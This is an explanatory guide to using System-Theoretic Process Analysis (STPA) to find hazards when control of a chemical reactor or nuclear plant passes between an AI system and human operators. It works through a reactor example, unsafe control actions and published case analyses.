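# Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to Find Handover Failures Between AI Systems and Control-Room Operators

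## Handover between operators and AI, and accidents as control problems

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method for working out in advance how a system could hurt people or damage its surroundings. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed it for systems in which software and people control something dangerous together. Older methods are mostly used to find parts that might break, while STPA is used to find ways control could be inadequate, whether or not a part breaks. Leveson (2026) reports in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that STPA is widely used in aviation, defence and the car industry, but less in process plants such as refineries and chemical works.

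Control of a running process can be lost during a handover. As AI systems come closer to use in control rooms, each one that can start or stop acting on the plant creates new occasions for it to hand the process to an operator or take it back.

### What operators do, and where AI comes in

A control-room operator runs a process they mostly cannot see. Screens show temperatures, flows and levels, and alarms sound when a value leaves its set range. The operator works out what is happening, plans a response and carries it out from the desk or by sending someone to a valve. Automatic controllers usually make the second-by-second adjustments. A simple control loop, for example, can hold the level in a tank without anyone touching it. Operators used to control the process directly, following set procedures. Now, as Leveson describes it, they mostly supervise the automation, which takes more thinking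 and is harder to set out in a written procedure.

*AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) describes several ways AI could enter this arrangement in nuclear plants. An alarm filter sorts the many alarms that a disturbance can set off. An adviser proposes a diagnosis or a next step and leaves the operator to act. A shared controller does part of the work, as when a semi-automated procedure system carries out some steps and the operator does the rest. A supervised controller runs the process alone while operators watch and can interrupt. Small versions of supervised controllers exist. Bye recalls a machine-learning agent, presented at the US nuclear regulator's 2024 conference, that controlled the level of a tank in the chemical industry where a conventional controller was inadequate. For nuclear control rooms, Bye is mostly describing possibilities, and expects that normal industrial plants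 will still need some kind of human oversight.

Filters and advisers have no authority over the plant, so strictly they have nothing to hand over. They still matter because a filter that hides the wrong alarm gives the operator a false picture of the plant, and the operator may have to take control based on that picture.

### Two directions of handover

A handover is a transfer of authority over a process between an AI system and a human, in either direction. The AI may encounter a fault it cannot manage and issue a takeover request, a signal for the operator to take control. An operator may also bring a unit up to steady running by hand and then switch it to the AI.

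The meaning of "handover" varies. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) classifies transfers by who starts them and which way control passes, and reserves "handover" for a human passing control to the machine, usually when there is no emergency. In a "takeover", the machine passes control to the human, and in an "override", either side claims control for itself. The AI rarely overrides the operator in that scheme, and does so only when the operator is performing very badly. Hazard analysis is better served by a wider sense of "handover" that covers all these transfers, because in each case the analyst needs to know who is controlling the plant and whether the operator's understanding of this matches the software's state.

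Control rooms have long had handovers between operators at shift change. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before they were due to take over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. They could also ask the outgoing operator questions. In contrast, a takeover request from an AI system usually arrives because something is already wrong, and it may leave the operator only seconds or minutes to prepare.

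### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing about conventional automatic control, mainly in process plants. She starts from the observation that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, "an arbitrary collection of tasks". The main ones are monitoring the automation and intervening when it fails to handle a situation.

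Taking over control requires skills that fade with disuse. Bainbridge cites studies of process operators changing a plant's output level. Experienced operators made few adjustments and the output moved smoothly to its new value, while inexperienced operators made it oscillate around the target. An experienced operator who has only monitored for a long time may now perform like an inexperienced one. Yet operators have to intervene when the process is misbehaving, so they need more skill than usual and preferably a lighter workload. Their knowledge of the plant fades too, since people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

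An operator who must act immediately after taking over lacks the predictions and decisions about the process that someone in active control builds up over time. Monitoring the process more closely doesn't solve this, because vigilance experiments found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where little happens for more than about half an hour. Automation can also hide a fault by correcting for it, so that the trend becomes visible only once it is beyond control.

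Bainbridge's remedies depend on how fast a failure develops. She recommends automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. Where a failure runs its course in seconds, she calls for a reliable automatic response. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says the process should not be built. Where operators have time to act, she recommends keeping them in practice through manual control during each shift or simulator training. Her last irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the greatest spending on operator training.

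It is unclear how far the argument from 1983 applies to AI. Leveson expects AI in process control to make the operator's difficulties worse, but she says so in one sentence and gives no data. Bye doubts that AI will add new kinds of human failure to those that automation already brings, on the grounds that the operator's role matters more than the technology. Bye also leaves open whether people who have only ever monitored a system will be able to intervene at all. On either view, the evidence from conventional automation is the place to start, and there are few studies of AI handover in working control rooms that could replace it.

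### Accidents as failures of control

Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as keeping a system's behaviour within constraints, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor. Losses occur when interactions between the system's parts break a constraint.

A single control loop illustrates most of the idea. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, issues control actions to a controlled process, such as opening a valve or switching off a heater. Sensors and displays return feedback, which the controller uses to update its process model, its current picture of the state of the process. In software, this model may be a few variables; in a person, it is called a mental model. The controller chooses its next action from the model, not directly from the process. If the pressure reading climbs, the model changes to "pressure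 too high" and the controller opens a valve. If the reading is late or comes from the wrong part of the vessel, the controller keeps acting on an inaccurate model, and even flawless decision rules will produce the wrong action.

A control room with an AI system has two controllers, the human operator and the AI. *Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020) places the operator above the automated controllers, which act on the physical process. The operator therefore needs a model of the plant and a model of the AI, including what it is doing and where it will stop. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) lists four conditions for control: a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to affect the process, a way to observe it, and a model of it. In a handover, the power to affect the process can be transferred at the press of a button, but the new controller has to build its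 own model.

### When nothing has broken

Leveson and Stephanopoulos (2014), in *A system-theoretic, control-inspired view and approach to process safety*, retell an accident at a batch reactor in England that Trevor Kletz had reported in 1982. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser that removed heat. Its specification required it to respond to any fault signal by sounding an alarm and leaving the controls where they were. One day it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, just after it had added catalyst and begun to increase the cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and held the water at its low rate. The operators looked for the cause of the alarm and found that the oil level was normal. By then the reactor had overheated, and the relief valve opened and discharged the reactor's contents into the air.

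The computer ran a fixed program, not AI, but the event resembles a handover. A fallback trigger, a condition meant to start a transfer of control, had fired. The computer stopped adjusting the reactor while the people who now needed to manage it were busy with a gearbox. The oil signal was false, so one could fairly call the sensor faulty, although Leveson and Stephanopoulos write that no component failed. The distinction hardly matters, because the computer would also have stopped adjusting the cooling water if the oil had really been low.

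A method that lists component failures can miss this. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) takes the parts of a system and asks how each could fail and with what result. An analyst filling in an FMEA table might reasonably write "alarm sounds, controls hold" against "gearbox oil sensor, false low reading" and go on to the next line. The danger came from holding the controls at one particular minute of the batch, which no line in the table covers. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) says a component fails when it does not perform its intended function. By that definition the controls did not fail, because they were meant to hold the water flow constant.

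According to Leveson and Thomas's handbook on STPA (2018), analysing a system part by part works only if the parts behave the same alone as they do together and no feedback loops connect them. An operator and an AI that pass control back and forth meet neither condition. This criticism only partly applies to hazard and operability studies (HAZOP), which are common in process plants, because they look for deviations such as "no flow". A team had done a study of that type on the English plant, but its members did not understand how the computer worked, so the team was partly to blame, regardless of the method's merits.

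*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that AI, too, can operate exactly as trained and still lead to a hazard. Suppose an AI holds a reactor at a steady temperature through a hot afternoon by opening the cooling valve further as the cooling water warms. When the valve is fully open, the AI issues a takeover request, as designed. The operator accepts promptly, as trained, and takes over a reactor that looks normal but has no spare cooling capacity. An inspector who checked the AI, the alarm and the operator separately would find nothing wrong with any of them.

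### The four steps, and three causes to look for

STPA applies STAMP to a system that has not yet had its accident. A companion method, CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), applies it to one that has. Leveson and Thomas divide STPA into four steps:

1. The analysts and stakeholders agree which losses they will not accept, which system states (hazards) could lead to them, and which constraints would prevent those states.
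2. The analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of the controllers, the controlled processes, and the control actions and feedback that run between them.
3. For each control action they ask in what context it would lead to a hazard if the controller gave it, withheld it, mistimed it or kept it up for the wrong length of time.
4. They work out loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might issue an unsafe action, or why a safe one might not take effect.

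Three kinds of cause deserve the closest attention in handovers, and all three contributed to the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands. Leveson analysed the accident, which involved conventional automation, from the Dutch Safety Board's report. Operators were restarting a reactor after a maintenance stop and warming it with ethylbenzene, which began to react with the catalyst and give off gas. A protection system closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, as its designers had intended, but this trapped the gas and the reactor exploded.

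The control structure was flawed from the start. Engineers had configured the automatic control system for normal running, so it gave the operators little or no help during start-up, when they most needed it, and did not stop the process as temperature and pressure rose to unsafe levels. Management seems to have relied on the operators to notice something strange and halt the process, without giving them the training or information to do so.

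The operators had incomplete feedback because the reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect the hotspots that formed, and nothing showed them how fast the temperature was rising. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) lists missing, delayed and unclear information as problems that STPA commonly checks for with human operators. A takeover request can have any of these problems. For example, it may arrive too late or omit the reason for the request.

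The operators' mental model also did not match the plant. They took the alarms and pressure swings for normal start-up behaviour, thought the reactor was warming too slowly, and added heat. Better readings might have corrected them, but the displays were not the only source of the error. The designers also believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had shown this for an earlier composition of the catalyst, but nobody repeated them after the composition changed.

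## Defining the hazards and drawing the control structure

STPA starts with losses and works down to details such as valves, alarms and takeover requests. If analysts started with the details, their first guesses about what might go wrong would limit what they looked for.

Thomas's teaching exercise in *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* makes a good running example. A toxic catalyst flows into a reactor, where the reaction produces heat and pressure. Cooling water and a condenser remove the heat. An operator starts and stops the process, and a computer opens and closes the catalyst valve and the water valve. The plant closely resembles the English batch reactor that Kletz reported.

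Thomas's exercise contains no AI, so the AI system in the running example is invented for illustration. It decides how much catalyst and water should flow and can hand control to the operator. The computer remains as a conventional controller and moves the valves to reach the flows that the AI or the operator sets.

### Losses, hazards and constraints

Thomas gives two losses for the plant: people die from exposure to the toxic chemical, and the company loses money. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a cause in a loss, and "exposure to the toxic chemical" is a cause. A bursting reactor could kill someone who never breathed the chemical. The running example therefore has slightly wider losses:

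- **L-1:** Death or injury
- **L-2:** Loss of equipment or production

The next step is to define the hazards, which must meet three criteria from Leveson and Thomas. A hazard is a state of the whole system, it leads to a loss in some worst-case environment, and the system should never be in it. A toxic release meets all three, even though the wind might carry the chemical away from everyone. The wind is not a hazard, because the plant's designers cannot control it. "The water valve sticks" is a fault in one component, so it belongs among the causes. "The reactor contains catalyst" fails the third criterion, because the plant can't make anything without it.

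Thomas's two hazards are a toxic release and an inability to produce the product, "chemical X". The wider L-1 calls for one more, to cover the bursting reactor:

- **H-1:** The plant releases toxic chemical. [L-1, L-2]
- **H-2:** Pressure in the plant exceeds its design limit. [L-1, L-2]
- **H-3:** The plant cannot produce chemical X. [L-2]

The brackets link each hazard to its losses. Later steps add similar links, so a reviewer can trace any finding back to the losses it could cause. Leveson and Thomas suggest listing no more than about seven to ten hazards and avoiding the word "unsafe", because "the reactor is in an unsafe state" does not specify which state to prevent.

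A safety constraint usually restates a hazard as a requirement to prevent it. H-1 becomes **SC-1**, "the plant must not release toxic chemical", and H-2 becomes **SC-2**, "pressure in the plant must stay below its design limit". Constraints can also cover what must happen if prevention fails. For example, **SC-4** might read "if the plant releases toxic chemical, the staff must detect the release and keep people away from it". SC-4 does not mention gas detectors or sirens, because choosing a solution this early can lead analysts to overlook better ones.

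Large hazards can be split by asking what someone has to control in order to prevent them. For H-2 the answer is the water and the catalyst, which gives two sub-hazards:

- **H-2.1:** Cooling removes too little heat for the catalyst already reacting.
- **H-2.2:** Catalyst enters faster than the available cooling can handle.

The analysts also have to decide which situations to study. Berger (2024), in *STPA Guide*, written for the Finnish research centre VTT, recommends listing the operating contexts during step 1, earlier than Leveson and Thomas do, so that analysts don't miss problems that arise only in certain combinations of conditions. For the reactor, the list would include start-up, steady running, shutdown, hot days when the cooling water is warm, and shift change. Berger also suggests keeping a first analysis small by leaving out restarts and shutdowns or studying them separately.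 Leaving them out of a handover analysis would be a mistake, because the Moerdijk explosion happened during a restart.

Analysts also keep a hazard on the list when safeguards against it already exist. The reactor may have a relief valve and an automatic trip, but STPA analysts assume the worst case, in which these might not work or might not be enough.

### Is a bad handover a hazard or a cause?

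An analyst worried about handovers may want to list "H-4: The handover fails" as a hazard, and there are some good reasons to. A reactor that nobody is controlling is a state of the whole system that designers can act on and that leads to a loss in the worst case. Leveson and Thomas give an uncontrolled aircraft as an example of a specific condition that would make flight unsafe. Berger's list of hazards from published analyses includes "Inability to remote control", which is a loss of control and not a physical event. Listing such a hazard also ensures that the analysis covers the handover, because the later steps have to explain how the hazard could arise.

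The problem with H-4 is that a handover can succeed and still end in an explosion. In the hot-afternoon example, the operator accepts promptly, so H-4 has not occurred, but there is no cooling left to use. An unanswered takeover request can also be harmless, if the reactor is cold and empty. The constraint derived from H-4 would be "the handover must succeed", which draws attention away from designs that shut the reactor down and never need the operator to take over in a hurry.

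Most descriptions of a bad handover give causes that people mistake for hazards. Leveson and Thomas use "the operator is distracted" as an example of this mistake. "The operator accepts too late" and "the AI gives no reason" each describe one controller's behaviour, so they belong in steps 3 and 4.

For a process plant the better choice is to keep the physical hazards at the top and to put the loss of control beneath them, worded as a condition of the plant:

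- **H-2.3:** Neither the AI nor the operator is adjusting the flows while catalyst is reacting.

This covers the period in the English accident when nobody was adjusting the water. It doesn't need to cover every bad handover. For example, if the operator and the AI both adjust the water and undo each other's changes, the result already falls under H-2.1. An aircraft can become dangerous within seconds of losing its controller, so in that case the loss of control may deserve a place at the top of the list.

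Analysts can correct mistakes in the hazard list later. Every unsafe control action must trace back to a hazard, so if an analyst finds an important unsafe control action that doesn't trace to any hazard on the list, a hazard is missing and the analyst can add it.

### Drawing the reactor

A control structure places each controller above whatever it controls, so vertical position shows authority. Control actions point down and feedback points up. Horizontal arrows carry other information, such as messages between equals. The drawing shows functions, not equipment, so an arrow from the AI is labelled "set water flow" rather than "network cable". Leveson and Thomas also warn against labels such as "command" and "status", because they hide the details that the later steps examine.

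The reactor's control structure has six elements. Shift management is at the top, followed by the operator, the AI system, the conventional controller, and the plant. The AI developer is to one side, above the AI system, because the developer can change how the AI behaves without acting on the plant directly.

| Controller → what it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Shift management → operator | Set staffing and production targets; decide when the AI may run | Shift log; reports of takeovers and alarms |
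| AI developer → AI system | Install updates; set operating limits and fallback triggers | Performance logs; record of takeover requests |
| Operator → AI system | Start or stop a batch; take control; give control to the AI | Who is in control; next planned change; spare cooling capacity; takeover request and its reason |
| Operator → conventional controller | Set catalyst and water flows (manual mode); emergency stop (any mode) | Flows, temperature, pressure, valve positions; alarms; whose settings are in force |
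| AI system → conventional controller | Set catalyst and water flows (AI mode); release control | Flows, temperature, pressure, valve positions; whose settings are in force |
| Conventional controller → plant | Open or close the catalyst valve; open or close the water valve | Flows, temperature, pressure, valve positions |

Two horizontal arrows complete the drawing. The developer sends manuals and update notices to the operator and shift management, and shift management tells the developer about changes to the plant.

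The feedback column comes from a procedure that Leveson and Thomas describe. The analyst takes a controller's responsibility, asks what the controller must know to carry it out, and then asks where that knowledge could come from. Suppose the operator is responsible for taking over before the AI runs out of cooling. The operator must then know how much cooling is left. The operator could learn this from the position of the water valve or a direct display of spare capacity, but not from the temperature, because the AI is holding it steady. A designer who started from the existing screens might never have added the valve position or the capacity display.

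The same procedure works for the information the AI receives about the operator. The AI receives only the commands to take control and to give it back, and perhaps a signal that someone has logged in at the desk. No signal shows whether that person has understood the takeover request or is looking at another unit. If the AI is responsible for handing over only to an operator who is ready, the drawing lacks the feedback this requires, and the designers must either add it or give the responsibility to someone else.

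The takeover request looks like a command because it makes the operator act, but it counts as feedback under Leveson and Thomas's distinction between control and the ability to trigger a response, so it goes on an upward arrow. In their example, a pilot who declares an emergency makes air traffic control respond but has no authority over it, so the declaration is feedback. Step 3 covers only control actions, but an AI that decides when to send the takeover request can time it badly, so it is sensible to put the request on the step 3 list as well. Leveson and Thomas say a wrong label here rarely changes the results much, since step 4 covers missing and delayed feedback.

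Authority needs to be defined in written rules as well as shown by position in the diagram. In the running example, the operator holds final authority and can take control at any time without the AI's agreement. The conventional controller follows one source of flow settings at a time. After sending a takeover request, the AI is supposed to keep adjusting the flows until the operator takes control. The arrows show only that a channel exists for each command or reading, not that these rules will be followed. The later steps of the analysis cover what happens if the operator does not respond or if the AI stops adjusting the flows too early.

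### Nine ways for controllers to work together

The standard rules for drawing a control structure suit a chain of command, but an operator and an AI that pass control back and forth only partly form one. *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) describes nine interactions found in teams that a hazard analysis should address. It starts from human teams and from aircraft concepts in which machines are meant to work in a similar way. It defines the interactions largely through small diagrams, which can be adapted to the reactor, and four of the interactions matter most for handovers.

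**Shared authority** means two controllers can act on the same process. Suppose a revised design lets the operator trim the water flow while the AI is running. The operator raises the flow, the temperature drops, and the AI lowers the flow again to bring the temperature back up, though each action is reasonable on its own. On the diagram, shared authority adds a second arrow into the conventional controller, a rule beside it for which command takes priority, and feedback to each controller about what the other has just done. Sharing isn't always a fault. Leveson and Thomas point out that letting several people abort an operation directly can be useful, and the reactor's emergency stop works in any mode for that reason.

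**Transfer of authority** is the handover itself. It adds the arrows for requesting, taking, giving and releasing control. It also adds an entry, "who is in control", to the process models of the operator, the AI and the conventional controller. All three entries must be updated in a handover, but they may not change at the same time. If the AI releases control before the operator takes it, nobody is adjusting the flows. If the operator takes control and the AI does not register it, the AI may keep calculating settings that have no effect and treat the plant's behaviour as the result of its own actions.

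In **dynamic authority**, what each controller may do changes with the circumstances. The AI might set both flows during steady running, only the water during start-up, and neither after a sensor fault. Unlike a transfer, this change can happen without a request or an acceptance, as when the AI's authority grows because the reactor has moved from start-up to steady running. Each arrow therefore needs a note of the conditions under which it applies, and both controllers need feedback when those conditions change. An operator who believes the AI can still shut off the catalyst will wait for it to do so. The analyst should also compare authority with responsibility. The two can be mismatched even if no one has made a mistake, for example when shift management holds the operator responsible for the reactor's pressure but only the AI can set the flows.

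**Cognitive alignment** concerns whether the controllers' models of the situation fit together. To check this, the analyst lists inside each controller's box what that controller takes to be true about the plant and the other controller. In the hot-afternoon case, the operator's list reads "temperature normal" and the AI's reads "water valve almost fully open". Both lists are accurate, but the operator is unprepared because the valve position is missing from the operator's list.

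Exchanging more information at handover could bring the two lists closer. McDermott and Folds (2024), in *Use of STPA for Analyzing Information Flows in Distributed Autonomous Systems*, suggest that a transfer of authority may require the two sides to tell each other their intent, the rules they are following, their plans, and their capabilities and limitations. They add that the two sides may have to do this without open-ended conversation, which an outgoing operator at shift change can usually offer. For the reactor, the AI would have to pass on several facts that a light reading "AI fault, take control" does not convey: that it was holding 80 degrees, that its rules forbid reducing the catalyst during a batch, that it planned to open the water valve further, and that the valve has almost no travel left.

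McDermott and Folds use a diagram in which the human controller has models of both the plant and the automation, while the automated controller has only a model of the plant. Kopeikin and colleagues give both controllers models of their collaborators. The second version suits handovers better because an AI that chooses when to hand over relies on some assumption about the operator, even if only that someone will respond within 30 seconds. Writing that assumption inside the AI's box in the diagram makes it possible to check.

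The other five interactions matter in some control rooms more than others:

- **Lateral coordination** is an exchange between controllers at the same level, as when two units share a cooling-water supply. It adds a horizontal arrow.
- **Mutually closing control loops** means that one controller completes another's loop. The AI changes a flow, for example, and a field operator reads the gauge that shows the effect. The feedback arrow then passes through a second controller, who may be busy.
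- **Dynamic hierarchy** is a change in who supervises whom. If the AI could lock out the operator's commands in an emergency, the two boxes would swap places, and the analyst would need a second drawing.
- **Dynamic membership** means that controllers or processes join and leave. A second operator who comes to help during an upset needs a box, and so does the question of which flows that person may set.
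- **Dynamic connectivity** means that links come and go. If the AI runs on a remote server, every arrow to and from it needs a mark to show that it can disappear.

Kopeikin and colleagues sorted 101 interactions from the aerospace literature by these categories. They found more complex interactions in systems not yet in service than in those already in use, but say their sample is not representative. They also distinguish controllers developed together from those that "meet in field". An AI bought from a vendor and installed in a 20-year-old control room falls into the second group, and its developer may know little about what the operators can see.

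There is still little evidence that the nine interactions improve an analysis. Kopeikin's 2024 MIT thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, builds them into an extended method called STPA-Teaming. Analysts use it to look for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority, partly by examining unsafe combinations of control actions from several controllers. Kopeikin applied it to crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together and found causal factors that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one aviation case analyzed by the method's developer.

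### Johnson's extension for coordination

An older extension, STPA-Coordination, comes from Johnson's 2017 MIT thesis, *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination*. Johnson argues that when decisions depend on one another, safety depends partly on how well the decision-makers coordinate, and that existing methods gave analysts little help in examining this. STPA-Coordination keeps the ordinary STPA steps and adds others for examining how flawed coordination could lead to unsafe control. As a guide, Johnson supplies four cases of flawed coordination and nine coordination elements. These elements are closer to a checklist of what controllers need to work together, while Kopeikin's nine interactions describe how controllers can be connected.

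Authority, communication, predictability and common understanding are among the elements, according to Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*. Applied to the reactor, they lead to questions such as these:

- Do the operator and the AI agree on who may change the water flow at this moment?
- Can the operator predict what the AI will do in the next few minutes?
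- Do both take "ready for handover" to mean the same thing?

Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2024) stress in *Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML* that coordination and communication are not the same. An AI can keep sending the operator accurate messages while the two work towards different goals.

Stensrud and colleagues applied the method to a Norwegian military course in which pairs of operators managed up to three drones and switched roles. During the switches, operators sometimes misjudged whether a message was an order or a suggestion from an equal, which delayed tasks. The course was a small training programme, not a control room, but a similar ambiguity could easily arise at the reactor. "Increase water flow" on the AI's screen might be a recommendation, a report of what the AI is doing, or a request for the operator to do it, so the analyst should specify which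 on the arrow's label.

Johnson compared STPA-Coordination with official hazard analysis results for bringing uncrewed aircraft into military and civil flight operations, and reported that it gave additional insight into hazardous coordination. It also produces many results to review. Pennington (2024), in *A Model-Based and System-Theoretic Approach to Design Advanced Autonomy*, applied it to a concept for AI "wingmen" flying alongside human pilots and derived 290 loss scenarios and causal factors, which led to 83 design considerations. Pennington and colleagues put the time needed to build the analysis in modelling software at 54 hours. For a single reactor with one operator and one AI, the nine interactions and a few coordination questions may be enough. The full extension makes more sense where several operators and several AI systems share a plant.

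### Common drawing errors

The most damaging error in a handover analysis is leaving the transfer of control out of the diagram. The analyst draws one arrow to the conventional controller from the operator and another from the AI, and perhaps writes "manual/auto" between them. Both arrows are correct, but step 3 works through the control actions on the diagram, and these don't include taking, giving or releasing control. The analysis will then cover every way of setting the water flow wrongly but miss what happens if the AI releases control too early. The analyst can quickly check for this error by looking for the arrow that changes who is in control. If the change happens automatically, for instance when a sensor fails, that arrow starts at the software that makes the switch.

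Analysts can also mistakenly draw an AI adviser as though it had no influence. Because an adviser cannot move a valve, they may give it a box with no arrow to anyone, or include it under "displays". *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes the kind of influence this would miss, using a hypothetical AI that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. If its recommendations keep changing or take too long to understand, controllers may start to ignore them all, or may accept them without understanding them. Either way, the AI has changed what the controllers do. An adviser's recommendations therefore need their own arrow to the operator, labelled with what they contain. The reactor's AI needs this arrow too if it keeps giving advice after the operator has taken control.

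The third error is to use one diagram for several modes. In AI mode, the operator supervises the AI and the AI sets the flows. In manual mode, the operator bypasses the AI. For a few seconds during a handover, both may be sending settings to the conventional controller, or neither may be. A single diagram shows the operator and the AI as always able to set the flows, which is never true of the design. It also makes feedback that the operator gets only in manual mode appear to be always available. The remedy is to draw separate diagrams for AI mode, manual mode and the transfer, and to go through them arrow by arrow. In the transfer diagram, the analyst should ask which readings the operator has before taking control and which arrive only afterwards. If the reading for spare cooling capacity arrives afterwards, the operator has to decide whether to accept control of the reactor without knowing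 how much cooling is left.

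## Finding the unsafe handover actions

In step 3, analysts go through the control actions on the diagram one at a time and ask when each could lead to a hazard. Each answer is an unsafe control action (UCA). Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways in which a control action can be unsafe, and Thomas gives examples of each for the computer that works the reactor's valves:

- **Not given:** The computer does not open the water valve when the catalyst valve is open.
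- **Given:** The computer closes the water valve while the catalyst valve is open.
- **Given too early, too late or in the wrong order:** The computer opens the water valve more than a set number of seconds after the catalyst valve.
- **Stopped too soon or kept up too long:** The computer stops opening the water valve too soon while the catalyst valve is open.

The last type applies only to actions that have a duration, such as opening a valve. Pressing a "take control" button has no duration, so if an operator takes control and hands it back before the trouble is over, the analyst records a "give control" that came too early. The second type also covers actions of the wrong size or in the wrong direction, such as setting a water flow too low.

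Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete, but that claim doesn't extend to the contexts. An analyst who never thinks of a hot afternoon can fill in every column of the table and still miss the case where the reactor has run out of cooling. Berger therefore has analysts examine combinations of operating contexts, control actions and process models before applying the four types. The list of contexts from step 1, which includes start-ups, hot days and shift changes, is useful here.

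### Writing an entry that someone can use

A UCA has five parts: the controller it comes from, the type, the control action, the context, and a link to one or more hazards. Here is one for the reactor:

*The AI releases control before the operator has taken it, while catalyst is reacting [H-2.3].*

The source is the AI, the action is "release control", and the type is "too early". The context is that catalyst is reacting in the reactor and the operator has not yet taken control. H-2.3 is the state in which nobody is adjusting the flows.

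By contrast, the entry "handover happens too early" could mean that the AI gave up control before the operator was there to take it, or that the operator gave the reactor back before anyone had fixed the fault. The first calls for a change to the AI's software and the second for a change to the operator's procedure or display, so a designer can't tell from the entry what to change. A tester can't tell what to test either, because the entry gives no reference point for "too early".

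Leveson and Thomas warn about two subtler mistakes. One is to write the outcome where the context should be, as in "the AI releases control, resulting in an explosion". The other is to put a controller's belief into the context, as in "the operator gives control back, wrongly thinking that the fault has cleared". The context should be the actual condition, "while the fault is still present". A wrong belief is only one reason an operator might do this. The operator might also press the wrong button, or follow a procedure that says to give control back after ten minutes, and an entry limited to the wrong belief would leave those cases out.

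Negating a UCA gives a constraint on the controller, such as "the AI must not release control before the operator has taken it, while catalyst is reacting". In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) does the same with the operator's UCAs and uses the results to write and check operating procedures, for example "the operator shall take control within Y seconds of the request". Y has to be based on how fast the reactor heats up and how fast people can respond, because writing the rule does not make it achievable.

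### A generic analysis of AI takeover in nuclear plants

Mascherona, Puisa and two colleagues, all at the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald, applied this step to the handover itself in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (2025). Small modular reactors are a relatively new type of nuclear plant that relies heavily on passive safety measures, which work through basic physics without power or human action. These measures can't deal with every accident, so some active control remains, and the authors expect AI to take on more of it over time. They assume that AI is suitable in principle and ask how to make the risk of passing control between AI and a human acceptable.

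Their example of what can go wrong is a 2010 incident, not involving AI, at Arkansas Nuclear One, a US plant. After an incomplete transfer of the control rods from automatic to manual, power climbed rapidly within about 40 seconds, and both power and coolant pressure became excessive.

UK law requires a plant's owner to keep reducing risk until further reductions would be grossly out of proportion to their benefit. Mascherona and colleagues say that to meet this test for a takeover, engineers must first find what could make it go badly, and they chose STPA to do this. The engineers would then apply established good practice, add safety margins against anything the analysis had missed and, if required, calculate probabilities.

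They define an **automation hazard** as an inadequate transfer of responsibilities between machine and human, in either direction, that causes a temporary or permanent loss of control over radiological hazards. Those hazards are inadequate control of radiation exposure, of the confinement of radioactive material, and of radioactive waste. This definition puts the bad handover at the top of the hazard list, where the running example has physical states such as excess pressure. That is understandable for an analysis that doesn't cover a particular plant, but it means every UCA leads to the same hazard, so the links can't be used to tell which UCAs matter most.

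The paper sorts automation into five levels:

1. **Manual control:** The human monitors, decides and acts.
2. **Basic automation:** The human decides, with help from alarms, displays and trend analysis.
3. **Intermediate automation:** Human and machine share control. The human can override the machine, and steps in when a fallback trigger appears, such as an exceeded safety margin, a fault in the automation or a departure from the conditions the design allows for.
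4. **High automation:** The machine controls the process under constant human supervision. The human intervenes in an emergency or when the machine asks.
5. **Full automation:** The machine alone decides, and humans deal only with strategic matters such as maintenance.

Takeover is an issue only at levels 3 and 4. At levels 1 and 2 the machine has no control to hand over, and at level 5, which the paper rules out for nuclear plants, nobody is standing by to receive it. The AI in the running example is at level 4.

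They derive seven generic control actions for levels 3 and 4. The human and the machine each watch for fallback triggers, and the machine also checks itself for faults. The machine can ask the human to take over, and the human can ask the machine to give control back. The human can also take control by overriding the machine, or pass control to it. The machine can override the human.

The paper treats watching for triggers as a control action, which is unusual because watching changes nothing in the plant. Under Leveson and Thomas's rules, a missed trigger would instead be a cause to look for in step 4. Still, this choice led to one of the paper's more useful findings, that a machine may stop watching for triggers before the takeover has finished. It may also watch for the wrong triggers or misread the right ones. The human may fail to watch, or may keep watching for a trigger that has already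 appeared instead of acting on it.

The other unsafe behaviours concern requests and transfers. The machine may not request a takeover when a trigger appears, or may request it only after the process has entered a critical phase that the human was supposed to control. The human may ask for control back too late, or without cause during a phase that the machine should handle. The human may also fail to take over when asked, start a takeover without completing it, or take over unprompted without knowing the current state of the process. The human may pass control to the machine despite a fallback trigger, or keep control through a phase that only the machine can handle safely. The machine may fail to take control in such a phase or when the human is inactive, or may take it too late.

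Mascherona and colleagues state that they show only a fragment of their results. The fragment has no entry for a machine that takes control from a human who is coping well, which is a serious omission if the full analysis lacks it too. Most of the contexts are also placeholders. "Critical phase" is meaningless until someone specifies the phase and the process, and "undue delay" also needs a definition.

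The causes come as a summary, without links to particular behaviours. On the AI side they include:

- wrong or missing feedback from sensors
- hardware trouble such as power loss, overheating or radiation damage
- software trouble such as wrong requirements, gaps in the training data, an overload of inputs, misplaced priorities, or noise taken for a real signal

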